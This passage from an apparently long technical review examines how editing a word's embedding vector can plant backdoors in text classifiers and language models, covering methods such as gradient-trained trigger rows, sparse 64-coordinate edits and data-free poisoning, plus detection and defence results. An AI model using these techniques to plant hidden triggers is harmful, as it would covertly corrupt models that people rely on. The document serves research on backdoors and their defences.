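Only the second edit changes the prediction, even though the first reverses the similarity score and the second hardly affects it. Researchers who report only nearest neighbours could therefore count the first edit as a successful attack on a language model and miss the second.

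The ablation test has limits as evidence about attacks. It sets coordinates to zero, but an attacker could choose other values. Its average over 10,000 predictions could hide large effects on a few tokens. It covers only the last four layers, so it does not show what happens when a change enters through the embedding table and passes through the whole model. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) cites other research that found that removing a few outlier coordinates from a model's weights can greatly reduce its performance.

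### Current text embeddings survive heavy deletion

Search systems usually rely on text encoders, models trained to turn a whole sentence or document into one vector. These vectors depend much less on individual coordinates than contextual embeddings from the later layers of models such as BERT and XLNet do. Takeshita and colleagues found between 1 and 32 outlier coordinates in each of six encoders. In five of them, removing the outliers affected retrieval about as much as removing the same number of ordinary coordinates. In the sixth, E5-Mistral, removing the 32 outliers slightly improved retrieval.

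They then removed a random half of the coordinates, repeated this ten times, and averaged the scores over 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks.

| Encoder | Coordinates kept | Classification score kept | Retrieval score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (base) | 384 of 768 | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Contriever | 384 of 768 | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| E5 (large) | 512 of 1,024 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 2,048 of 4,096 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
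| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 192 of 384 | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 384 of 768 | 97.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's summary puts every loss below 10 per cent, but Contriever lost almost 13 per cent of its retrieval score. (E5-Mistral's retrieval figure comes from a smaller version of the benchmark.)

How many coordinates an encoder can lose without performing much worse depends strongly on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that keeping only the first quarter of each vector's coordinates gave almost full performance. The first two of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 coordinates gave a classification score of 76.3, better than the 75.7 that E5-large reached with all 1,024. Retrieval was more sensitive, and its score fell by about 1.5 points when they kept 512 of gte-Qwen2's coordinates. Scores fell more for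 smaller encoders. On a task that groups texts by topic, keeping 128 coordinates lowered gte-Qwen2's score by 0.8 points and E5-large's by about 13. Choosing the coordinates at random gave similar results.

*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) goes further by also storing each remaining number less precisely, which is called quantisation. It cuts the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 4,096 coordinates of 32 bits to 64 coordinates of 2 bits, so each number can take only four values and the vector needs about a thousandth of the storage. The classification score fell from 89.5 to 88.6. Retrieval kept only about 71 per cent of its score at that size, and reaching 95 per cent took eight times as much storage.

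The gap makes sense because a sentiment classifier only has to separate a few groups of texts, while a search system has to pick the right document out of many similar ones. The retrieval figures are more relevant here because what a word means to a model often depends mainly on its nearest neighbours.

Many encoders now use Matryoshka representation learning, which trains the first 64, 128 or 256 coordinates to be useful on their own. In a search benchmark for program code, *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) reports that 256 of 768 coordinates kept 99.9 per cent of the retrieval score, 128 kept 97.5 per cent and 32 kept 83.9 per cent. Storing only the sign of each coordinate loses more retrieval quality. Two Matryoshka encoders in *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (2026) kept 79 and 80 per cent of their retrieval quality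 when their embeddings were reduced to the signs of the first 256 coordinates.

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoders did as well or better until about 80 per cent of the coordinates were removed, after which the Matryoshka encoders had a clear advantage. The Matryoshka encoders also had much more variation in their early coordinates. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found an uneven spread across the coordinates of three other Matryoshka models, whose first coordinates grouped Wikipedia and arXiv texts by subject better than the same number of shuffled or final coordinates.

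Removing coordinates does more harm in language models that generate text. Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed half of the final vector in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, together with the matching half of the output matrix. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen's score fell from 71.8 to 70.9 per cent and Llama's from 68.1 to about 58. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both scores fell from about 76 per cent to below 5. The difference may arise because a solution to a maths problem takes many tokens, and one wrong token can spoil the rest.

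The paper also counts SQuAD v2, a reading test, as a task on which halving did little harm to either model. But all four halved versions scored exactly 50.07 per cent. That is the share of questions that have no answer, so a model that never gave an answer would get the same score.

### Why deletion is survivable

Explanations differ for why so many coordinates are dispensable. Tsukagoshi and Sasano attribute it to redundancy. They estimated how many independent directions the vectors vary in by comparing each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For gte-Qwen2, whose embeddings have 3,584 coordinates, the estimate was between 11 and 38, depending on the task. Performance held up under the most deletion on the task types with the lowest estimates.

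Takeshita and colleagues (2025) doubt that redundancy is the main reason embeddings still work after losing coordinates. They trained two encoders. In the T5 encoder, for example, correlations between coordinates fell during training, but the share of performance that survived removing half the coordinates stayed about the same. They point instead to coordinates that make results worse. Removing one coordinate at a time from E5-large improved its average classification score in 430 of 1,024 cases, so a random deletion removes harmful coordinates along with helpful ones. Each of these effects was at most a few ten-thousandths of the score.

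Some of the effect would occur even if neither explanation were true. A cosine is a sum of many small terms, and a random half of them gives a good estimate of the whole. The errors are as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so most of them cancel. In a 1,024-coordinate version of the regular example, keeping a random 512 coordinates typically shifts a cosine of 0.5 by less than 0.03.

### Why surviving deletion does not mean surviving an edit

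An adversary who chooses the places and the values can make all the errors point the same way, as the 300-coordinate example shows. As before, u is the old word, t is the target, they disagree in 150 places, and an unedited vector for u scores 300 with u and 0 with t.

| Change to the vector for u | Coordinates changed | Score with u | Score with t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a random half | 150 | 150 | about 0 |
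| Delete every place where u and t disagree | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Flip random signs | 76 | 148 | about 0 |
| Flip signs where u and t disagree | 76 | 148 | 152 |
| Write values four times the usual size where they disagree | 31 | 145 | 155 |

After a random deletion, u is still far ahead, since even the best of 100,000 unrelated words would usually score only 50 to 55. Deleting chosen coordinates can at best produce a tie between u and t, whereas giving them false values lowers u's score and raises t's. Flipping 76 random signs lowers u's score exactly as much as flipping 76 chosen ones, but only the chosen flips build up t's score.

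Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters which coordinates of a real embedding are changed. When Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted only the coordinates that had helped retrieval, performance fell much faster than when they deleted coordinates at random. But they only tested deletion, and they chose the coordinates to suit whole benchmarks rather than one word. An attacker on a Matryoshka encoder might start with the early coordinates because they vary most, and the highest cosine an edit can reach depends on how much of the query's length lies in the edited coordinates.

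Redundancy also gives little protection against a single very large value. Suppose a stored vector of length one has 1,024 coordinates, each about 0.03 in magnitude. Deleting a random half of them lowers its cosine with an identical query from 1 to 0.71. Changing one coordinate to 3 instead lowers the cosine to 0.35 if the query's coordinate is positive and to 0.29 if it is negative. The false value more than triples the vector's length, so the other 1,023 coordinates, though unchanged, contribute less than a third as much to the cosine. The attacker has created a rogue dimension in a vector that had none. Standardisation would not necessarily undo this, since it rescales each coordinate by its spread over the whole collection, and one altered vector barely changes that spread.

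The deletion experiments also gave the system advantages that it would not have under attack. In the retrieval tests, the researchers removed the same coordinates from the queries and the documents, so the two remained comparable. In the classification tests, Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained a new classifier on the shortened vectors, which let it adapt to the remaining coordinates. An attacker would change one vector without changing anything it is compared with, and may need the system to fail on only one text. The scores are averages over thousands of texts, so a loss of 3 per cent is compatible with complete failure on some of them.

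## Can editing one word's vector control a text classifier?

The deletion experiments removed the same coordinates from every vector. Someone who can edit a text classifier's embedding table can instead rewrite one word's row and leave the rest of the model alone. Yang and colleagues did this in 2021 by replacing all 768 coordinates of a rare word's row. Two years later another team got nearly the same control over the classifier by changing only 64 coordinates. Most of these experiments used BERT, which dates from 2018 and is small by current standards. The evidence on newer models concerns whole vectors.

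### Replacing the whole row

In earlier attacks, the attacker inserted a rare word such as "cf" into some of the training texts, changed the labels of those texts, and trained the entire model on the data so that it would associate the word with the new label. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) added a step called embedding surgery. To make "cf" signal a positive review, the attacker finds common words that strongly predict a positive label, averages their vectors, and replaces the vector for "cf" with that average before training.

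Yang and colleagues also put the trigger word at random places in ordinary texts and gave all of those texts the target label, but they changed only the trigger's row. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce the model's error, and rescaled the row to its original length after each step to make the edit less conspicuous. They were trying to maximise the attack success rate, which is the share of texts from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class once the trigger is added.

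Nothing in this objective protects accuracy on ordinary text, and nothing has to, because the edited row plays no part unless the trigger occurs. This holds whatever texts the attacker used to learn the edit. Retraining the whole model offers no such guarantee, as these results for sentiment classifiers show:

| Test texts | Texts used to learn the attack | Success, one row edited | Accuracy, one row edited | Success, whole model retrained | Accuracy, whole model retrained |
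|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% | 92.55% | 100% | 91.51% |
| SST-2 | Wikipedia | 100% | 92.55% | 81.54% | 62.39% |
| IMDb | IMDb | 99.24% | 93.57% | 99.14% | 88.56% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 95.86% | 93.57% | 98.59% | 91.72% |
| IMDb | Wikipedia | 98.61% | 93.57% | 98.90% | 50.08% |
| Amazon | Amazon | 100% | 97.00% | 100% | 96.42% |
| Amazon | SST-2 | 73.11% | 97.00% | 98.50% | 96.46% |
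| Amazon | Wikipedia | 99.94% | 97.00% | 21.98% | 89.25% |

SST-2 consists of short extracts from film reviews, IMDb of full film reviews and Amazon of product reviews. On texts without an inserted trigger, accuracy on SST-2 was 92.55 per cent both before and after the edit, while accuracy fell by 0.01 points on IMDb and 0.03 on Amazon, probably because a few test reviews already contained the trigger. Before the edit, the SST-2 classifier gave the target label to 8.96 per cent of the texts with an inserted trigger, so that is roughly the rate of ordinary mistakes.

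The rows marked "Wikipedia" show results for the version of the attack that needs no data from the task. The attacker takes passages of general text, inserts the trigger and labels them all with the target class. The passages express little or no sentiment, but this doesn't matter because the trigger's vector only has to be trained to produce one label, whatever the surrounding text.

The weak result was for an edit learned on SST-2, which succeeded only 73.11 per cent of the time on Amazon reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute this to text length, since SST-2 training texts average 10 words and Amazon reviews average 78. They tested this by learning the edit on Wikipedia passages of 5 to 300 words. Five-word passages were enough to attack SST-2. On the two sets of longer reviews, passages shorter than 50 words worked poorly, but passages of more than 200 words raised success above 90 per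 cent on both.

A toy classifier that adds up a score for each word shows why text length could matter. If the edited trigger scores +15 and every other word in a negative review scores −1, the trigger outweighs the other words in a ten-word sentence but not in a 78-word review. BERT does not simply add up word scores, but the trigger still has to outweigh the rest of the text.

The attack also had a 100 per cent success rate on two tasks where the classifier compares a pair of sentences. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of SST with five labels, from very negative to very positive, and edited one rare word for each label. Each word made the classifier choose that word's label nearly every time, which it could not have done by merely confusing the classifier. Accuracy stayed at 54.59 per cent.

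### Why the edit survives further training

People who download a model often fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. Yang and colleagues edited a row, fine-tuned the model on clean texts for three passes, and measured the attack again. It succeeded between 98.33 and 100 per cent of the time in all four combinations of SST-2 and IMDb, with the lowest rate when the edit was learned on SST-2 and the model was fine-tuned on IMDb. The success rate of a backdoor planted by retraining the whole model fell to 34.60 per cent in the same test.

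The rarity of "cf" also helps the attack keep working after fine-tuning, which mainly adjusts the rows of words that occur in the training texts and so hardly changes the row for "cf". Fine-tuning does change the rest of the model, but the edited row still worked afterward, so the attack does not depend on the exact values of the other parameters.

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, tried whole-row edits in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their changes. Averaging shrinks one device's edit, but the other devices rarely see the trigger word, so they send almost no changes that would undo it. The model was DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and one device in 100 was an attacker. On a task that sorts news posts into 20 topics, the basic edit had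 a final success rate of 77 to 91 per cent, depending on how evenly the topics were spread over the devices. Training the row to work with several earlier versions of the shared model raised this to between 87 and 98 per cent.

### Changing 64 numbers out of 768

All of these attacks could change every coordinate in the row. *TrojBits* (Al Ghanim, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) confined the method of Yang and colleagues to blocks of 64 neighbouring coordinates. The blocks are this size because processors commonly move memory in 64-byte pieces and the table in these tests uses one byte per coordinate. The paper reports how the altered numbers affect the classifier, but it reports no attack on physical memory.

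They scored each coordinate in the trigger's row by how strongly it affected the classifier's error, and started with the 500 highest-scoring ones. They dropped coordinates that the attack had barely changed, and stopped when the attack's success began to fall quickly. Then they trained a block of 64 adjacent coordinates to have the same effect, penalizing departures from the values they had already found. Where one block wasn't enough, they spread the edit over two or three trigger words.

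The table gives the success rate at each stage, with the number of changed coordinates in brackets:

| Classifier and test texts | Top 500 coordinates | After dropping coordinates | Blocks of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 93.69% | 91.50% (145) | 94.63% (64, one word) |
| BERT, OffensEval | 74.17% | 92.08% (224) | 95% (192, three words) |
| BERT, AG's News | 99.25% | 95.90% (139) | 94.78% (128, two words) |
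| XLNet, AG's News | 86.19% | 91.42% (94) | 100% (64, one word) |
| XLNet large, SST-2 | 100% | 100% (500) | 100% (128, two words) |

OffensEval contains posts labelled as toxic or not, and AG's News contains stories labelled as world, sport, business or science. The edit did not change accuracy on texts without the triggers in any test.

Al Ghanim and colleagues write that changing more coordinates usually raises the success rate, but their results mostly don't show this. The success rate falls steadily as the edit gets smaller only for BERT on AG's News, and in three of the other four tests the smallest edit did best. The table is a poor guide to the effect of the number of coordinates, though, because its columns also differ in how the team chose and trained the coordinates and in the number of trigger words. Some of the differences are also tiny. The SST-2 test set has 873 sentences,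 about half of them negative, so the gap between 93.69 and 94.63 per cent is about four sentences.

Allowing more coordinates to change cannot really make the best available edit worse, because an edit that may change all 768 coordinates in the row can still leave 704 alone and change only the other 64. If an edit to 500 coordinates does worse than one to 64, then probably either training produced a poor edit or the 500 coordinates didn't include some useful ones.

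Changing 64 coordinates, one twelfth of the row, was enough for these two single-word attacks. Fewer might also have worked, since the team set the block size in advance and did not try smaller ones. The team also says that an attacker can use any consecutive block, and so doubts that guarding the most sensitive coordinates would help, but it publishes no comparison of different blocks. If this is right, a classifier's response to a static embedding does not depend on a few special coordinates, much as similarity between BERT's static embeddings does not.

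The rough count for piecewise-linear networks suggested that about three coordinates might control a two-label classifier if their values were unlimited. Here each coordinate was stored in one byte, which allows only 256 values within a fixed range. In a linear classifier that weighted all 768 coordinates equally, changing only 64 of them would mean moving each one 12 times as far as changing all 768 for the same effect, and the word's vector would move about 3.5 times as far. A cap on the values therefore raises the number of coordinates an attacker needs to change. Neither calculation is exact for BERT, which is not linear.

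The SST-2 result is the easiest of the five to interpret. For OffensEval and AG's News, the team inserted the same trigger several times in a text, so its edited vector entered the calculation at several positions. The team also tested only one label change on AG's News, from world news to sport, so the 100 per cent for XLNet may not hold for business or science stories.

The choice of trigger also mattered. On AG's News, "cf" never reached an acceptable success rate, and "bb" worked better. On OffensEval, a personal name was easier to turn into a signal for "not toxic" than any of the usual rare tokens. Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest that biases in the data, the tokenizer or word frequency may explain these differences. Another possible reason is that a sparse edit leaves most of the trigger's original vector unchanged, so the old values still affect the result.

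### Has the word changed its meaning?

Editing the vector for "cf" changes the word's meaning if meaning is measured by the classifier's output. The classifier labels a negative review containing the edited "cf" as positive, and the five-label experiment shows that an attacker can choose which label a word forces. These results do not show that "cf" became a synonym of "excellent" or any other word, because a label is not a word sense and neither Yang and colleagues nor Al Ghanim and colleagues report which words are closest to the edited vector.

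The edited "cf" probably behaves unlike any ordinary word. A good classifier will label "excellent costumes, terrible film" negative despite the word "excellent", but the edited "cf" overrides everything around it because it was trained to. Many different vectors for "cf" could produce the same label, and they need not be close to any real word's vector. Embedding surgery comes closer to giving the trigger an existing meaning, because it starts the trigger's vector at the average of the vectors for real positive words, but later training can move it away.

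These experiments also edited a word, "cf", that had almost no effect on a sentiment classifier beforehand, so the attacker had no strong old meaning to overcome. Turning "terrible" into "excellent" would better test whether changing a few coordinates can redirect a word. That edit would also be much harder to hide, because people use "terrible" in ordinary reviews and the classifier's accuracy would fall on texts that the attacker never touched.

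### Looking for a word that forces one label

To detect the attack, Yang and colleagues suggest inserting every rare word in the vocabulary, one at a time, into a small set of clean sentences with known labels. If the classifier then assigns nearly all of the sentences to one class, the inserted word is probably a trigger. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so even testing every token in 100 sentences would take only about three million classifications. Yang and colleagues don't report testing this method.

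*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested a related method on FLAN-T5-small, a small text-generating model. The method uses word frequencies in the training data to list suspicious words, then measures how often each one produces the target label. The real trigger had a much higher success rate than the other candidates. With fewer poisoned examples, the trigger stood out less in the word frequencies, so the defender had to test more words. These backdoors came from poisoned training data, but editing an embedding row directly leaves no trace in that data, so only the second step would help.

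Scanning one word at a time can miss an attack that needs several. The OffensEval attack split its edit among three trigger words, and one of them alone might have only a weak effect. Testing every pair of BERT tokens would mean about 466 million combinations, before counting the sentences each pair would be tested in. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a composite attack on language models that works only when all its trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, describes a backdoor that responds to the positions of tokens in the text and needs no trigger word. A word scan would not find it, though it doesn't involve editing a word's vector either.

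Defenders can also check each text as it arrives. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested three such methods on SST-2 against an attack that edited a word's whole vector. ONION, which removes words that make a sentence unusually improbable, cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 20.32 per cent. STRIP and RAP, which alter the text and check how the prediction responds, left it at 100 per cent.

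### Replacing rare words' rows in advance

Al Ghanim and colleagues propose changing some word vectors before an attacker does. For example, a site that wants to stop people from disguising toxic posts as harmless could replace the vectors of rare words with vectors of words that signal toxicity. An attacker who then alters part of one of these vectors starts from one that pushes the classifier towards the "toxic" label, and the edit leaves most of that vector unchanged.

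| Test texts (BERT) | Success without replacement | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.5% | 61.08% |
| OffensEval | 95% | 61.25% |
| AG's News | 94.03% | 24.25% |

The 96.5 per cent for SST-2 comes from a slightly more exact version of the edit that reached 94.63 per cent above. The replacement weakens the attack in all three cases, but the attack still works more than half the time on SST-2 and OffensEval.

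This defence could work only against a partial edit, because someone who can overwrite the whole row can erase the defender's vector. It also protects only one label at a time. Its effect on ordinary users is unclear because the paper gives no accuracy figures for the protected classifiers. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits the name "Mnassar" into pieces, the first of which is "mn", one of the usual triggers. If the row for "mn" now signals toxicity, the classifier could label a harmless post that mentions someone of that name as toxic.

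The same team suggests defending against the attack by shuffling the embedding table, so that the attacker's edit lands on the wrong word, or by using a model with a larger vocabulary. In a small trial of a larger vocabulary, the attack's success rate varied widely. Accuracy also fell because the tokenizer no longer suited the model, so the trial is weak evidence on whether a larger vocabulary helps.

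### Comparing each row with the original

Many classifiers start from a public model such as BERT, whose original word vectors anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues look for suspicious words in a classifier from an untrusted source by measuring how far each word's vector has moved from the original. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the vectors of common words further, so the method divides each distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency, with a minimum frequency of 20. In one SST-2 example, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1. The method then resets the 200 highest-scoring vectors to their original values.

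They combined this with fine-mixing, which resets a random share of the other weights and then trains the model on clean examples, usually 64. Against whole-row edits, the combination reduced the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to 14.25 per cent on SST-2, 7.3 per cent on IMDb and 5.9 per cent on Amazon, while accuracy fell by two to three points. On two sentence-pair tasks, the attack's success rate fell to 15.4 and 29.5 per cent, but accuracy dropped by about nine points.

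Resetting the rows accounted for much of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without that step, the SST-2 attack still succeeded 44.63 per cent of the time after fine-mixing, and 100 per cent of the time after a variant that keeps the most heavily changed weights. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone also left the success rate at 100 per cent, since a set of 64 sentences is unlikely to contain the trigger. If an attacker has changed only one row in a clean classifier, restoring that row's values should remove the attack completely, and much of the remaining 14.25 per cent may be ordinary classification errors.

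Zhang and colleagues did not test a sparse edit, but the comparison should catch one at least as easily. Fine-tuning barely moves a rare word's row, so even a few large changes would stand out. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) looks for individual weights that a backdoor has altered, which is better suited to finding a sparse edit. Both methods need an original that the defender can trust, and checksums have a similar limitation. A comparison made when the model is installed cannot detect later changes in memory.

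An attacker who expects the comparison can try to keep the trigger's row small while training the rest of the model to respond to it. After fine-mixing with the row reset, such an attack still had a success rate of 21.85 per cent on SST-2 and 32.48 per cent on a sentence-pair task. With the variant that keeps the most changed weights, the rate was about 60 per cent on both. Some backdoors barely involve the embedding table. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) describes one in the later layers of a sentence encoder, so replacing the table with a clean one does not remove it.

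*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that edits individual coordinates of word vectors. The defender has a training set that may contain poisoned examples, trains only the embedding table on it, and flags the rows that change most. In those rows, the defender replaces only the coordinates that changed a lot, using the values of the padding token, a filler token with no meaning. For rare-word triggers on SST-2, this cut the attack success rate from 100 to 5.97 per cent, while accuracy fell from 91.05 to 90.37 per cent.

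When the trigger was a phrase of common words, such as "I watched a 3D movie", restoring the words' original vectors still left the attack with a success rate of 99.88 per cent. Overwriting whole rows with padding values cut the rate to 4.91 per cent, and overwriting only the heavily changed coordinates cut it to 5.50 per cent. Restoring the vectors probably failed because the rest of the model had learned to react to the phrase's ordinary vectors. This would not happen with an edit to a single row, because the rest of the model would have learned nothing new. The defence also worked on Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, where it left the phrase trigger with a success rate of 5.17 per cent. The backdoor in all of these tests came from poisoned training data. The defence shows that changing part of a row can disable a trigger, which is easier than creating one.

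### Larger and newer models

Attacks on large language models still use rare trigger words, but most don't plant them by editing a single word's vector. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes the usual method as training on poisoned examples that pair a rare word or phrase with the output the attacker wants. *Lethe* (2025) mentions an attack that links a rare token to an output by updating a small subset of the model's parameters with about 15 examples. In a model with billions of parameters, a small subset can still contain far more numbers than one word's vector.

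In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrite the vectors of individual tokens in four large language models. They first search for a vector that pushes the model towards the chosen output, keeping the model frozen and limiting the total size of the change. Then they train the model to respond to this vector while keeping its internal activity close to normal. Finally, they change the vectors of several real tokens to match it. "Truck" and "lorry" can then trigger the same backdoor, so it affects both American and British users, and adding another trigger requires changing only that token's vector. They report success rates near 100 per cent on classification and text generation, in tests covering six languages.

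The attack shows that larger models can still be attacked through their token vectors. But it gives little indication of how few coordinates an attacker would need to change, because Yan and colleagues align whole vectors and also train the model to recognise the result. The classifiers attacked with *TrojBits* were not trained to recognise the altered vectors.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs this attack with a defence called BEEAR, which relies on the observation that different backdoors shift a model's internal vectors in roughly the same direction. The defender searches for a shift that produces harmful answers, then trains the model to answer safely even when that shift is present. This could work even if the defender doesn't know which token was edited, but they would need to know what kind of harmful output to look for.

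## Do sparse edits also steer large language models?

Changing 64 coordinates of one word's vector could control a text classifier, but that classifier had at most four labels. A language model selects each new token from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Several teams have shown that editing one input vector can determine a long sequence of these tokens, though the smallest such edit changed 256 coordinates. Bit-flip studies have changed as little as a single number, but the numbers they change lie outside the input embedding, and most of the flips make the model's answers worse without steering it toward specific new ones.

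### Forcing an exact continuation

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output someone could dictate by editing vectors just after the embedding layer, before the rest of the model processes them. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Choose random tokens as the input and look up their vectors.
2. Choose t more random tokens as the target, which is the exact continuation the model should produce.
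3. Add adjustments to the vectors of the first a input tokens, and tune the adjustments by gradient descent, usually for 300 steps, to make the target more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Count the attack as successful if the model's top choice at every step is the next target token.

Longer targets are harder to force. The longest target that an attacker can control, t_max, follows a simple law:

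t_max = κ · f · a / n

- **a** is the number of input tokens whose vectors the attacker edits.
- **f** is the fraction of coordinates the attacker may change in each of those vectors.
- **n** is the number of different inputs, each with its own target, on which the same adjustments must work.
- **κ** (kappa) is the number of output tokens that one fully editable vector controls. It differs between models and has to come from experiments.

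For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 coordinates per token, κ is about 128. One fully editable vector therefore controls about 128 tokens of output. If the attacker may change only an eighth of its coordinates, the limit falls to 128 × 1/8 = 16 tokens. It also falls to 16 if the whole vector is available but must work on eight inputs at once. Fort tested 12 combinations of a, f and n on this model, and all of them fit the law. (Leaving out the tests with partial vectors gives a κ of 119.)

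The proposed explanation is a matter of counting bits. Picking one token from Pythia's vocabulary of 50,304 takes log₂(50,304), or about 15.6 bits, and each coordinate is a 16-bit number, so in principle one coordinate could determine one token. In practice the attacker had to control χ bits of input for each bit of output, where

χ = (coordinates × 16) / (κ × 15.6).

For Pythia-1.4B this gives 2,048 × 16 / (128.4 × 15.6), or about 16. The 16 and 15.6 nearly cancel, so forcing each token also takes about 16 coordinates.

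| Model | Coordinates per vector | κ | Coordinates per forced token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |

Fort calls the ratio surprisingly constant, which is fair given that the largest model has about 85 times as many parameters as the smallest. But the number of coordinates doesn't explain all the variation between models. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ, and Phi-1 needs almost twice as many coordinates per token as Phi-1.5, whose vectors are the same length. All eight models are small and old by current standards.

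### Why 16 coordinates per token is only a ratio

For Pythia-1.4B, the study tested edits to a half, a quarter and an eighth of the coordinates. The sparsest edit changed 256 coordinates and controlled about 16 tokens. That is about 16 coordinates per token, but the study did not test whether changing only 16 coordinates would force the model to produce one chosen token.

The true number for one token could be lower, because Fort chose the coordinates at random, whereas an attacker could look for the most useful ones. The target tokens were also random, and a word that already fits the context should need a smaller change.

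It could also be higher. A random set of 256 coordinates will almost certainly include some useful ones, but a random set of 16 might not. The experiments also didn't limit how far each coordinate could move, and the paper leaves size-limited attacks to future work. With fewer coordinates to change, each would probably have to move further, as in the 300-coordinate example, and normalisation layers inside the model might then weaken the edit's effect.

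The value of t_max also depends on a loose threshold, since it is the target length at which success falls to 50 per cent. The paper's text defines success as the share of attacks that succeed, but its graph captions define it as the share of target tokens the model produced correctly. If the captions are correct, complete control of the output ends at shorter lengths than κ implies.

In the standard experiments, the edited tokens were the entire input. To test whether the effect survives in a longer text, Fort put random tokens between the edited vector and the target in Pythia-70M. Adding up to 100 made no visible difference. With about 2,000, the edited vector still controlled about 8 tokens, compared with 24 with no random tokens in between.

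These edits changed a token at one place in one input, but an edited row in the embedding table takes effect wherever the token occurs. The n in the law gives some idea of how much harder it is to make one edit work across many inputs. If Pythia-1.4B's law holds far beyond the eight inputs tested, editing one whole vector could force a different chosen token in each of about 128 unrelated inputs. A backdoor is easier because it needs only the same output every time. Yang and colleagues achieved this across whole test sets by replacing one row.

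Someone who can only supply text has much less control. Fort searched for replacement tokens at the start of a 40-token input to Pythia-70M. Forcing one output token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33. A better search might need fewer replacements, but the gap is large. Editing one token's vector in the same model controls about 24 output tokens.

### One vector in newer models

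Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on larger models in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed one trainable vector before a text, froze the model, and adjusted the vector until the model could reproduce the text. One set of texts consisted of random words, so the results are roughly comparable with Fort's.

| Model | Coordinates per vector | Tokens of random text | Coordinates per token |
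|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 139 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 316 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 5.2 |

The Pythia figure is close to the one from 2023, although the two experiments used different tests of success. The Llama models, released in 2024, need less than half as many coordinates per token. This is partly because many random words split into several tokens, and a model can predict some of the later ones. Excluding tokens that Llama-3.1-8B predicts without the vector, the vector accounts for about 623 tokens, or one for every 6.6 coordinates. These figures are also ratios of coordinates to tokens, not counts of edited coordinates, because every coordinate was free to change.

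Kuratov and colleagues required only 99 per cent of the tokens to be right, and they supplied the correct preceding text at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for 1,568-token book passages on Llama-3.1-8B and reached 99.96 per cent accuracy by that measure. But when the model had to continue from its own output, average accuracy was only 40 per cent, because one early error can disrupt everything after it.

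They then lengthened each passage one token at a time for as long as the model reproduced it perfectly. On average, one vector controlled 1,438 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 430 in Pythia-1.4B. Book text is partly predictable, so these figures aren't comparable with those for random words. The earlier team got only 160 tokens of book text with Pythia-1.4B, even with a less strict standard. How much a vector appears to control therefore depends partly on how well researchers search for the vector, and κ may understate what an attacker could do.

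As a passage grew, its vector followed a path that 30 to 100 directions describe almost completely, in a space of 2,048 to 4,096 coordinates. But an edit along a few directions need not be sparse, since moving from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1) follows a single direction and changes all four numbers. A stronger hint that sparse edits could work is that Tarasov and colleagues found equally good vectors for the same passage that lay far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. With so many solutions, one may exist that differs from an ordinary token's vector in only a few coordinates, but these experiments did not look for it.

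*Memory Tokens* (2025) applies the same idea to the embedding table. It adds a token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's row until the model reproduces a given text. An attacker who can write one row can therefore make a model recite a passage without any other access. However, this edit again sets every coordinate of the row.

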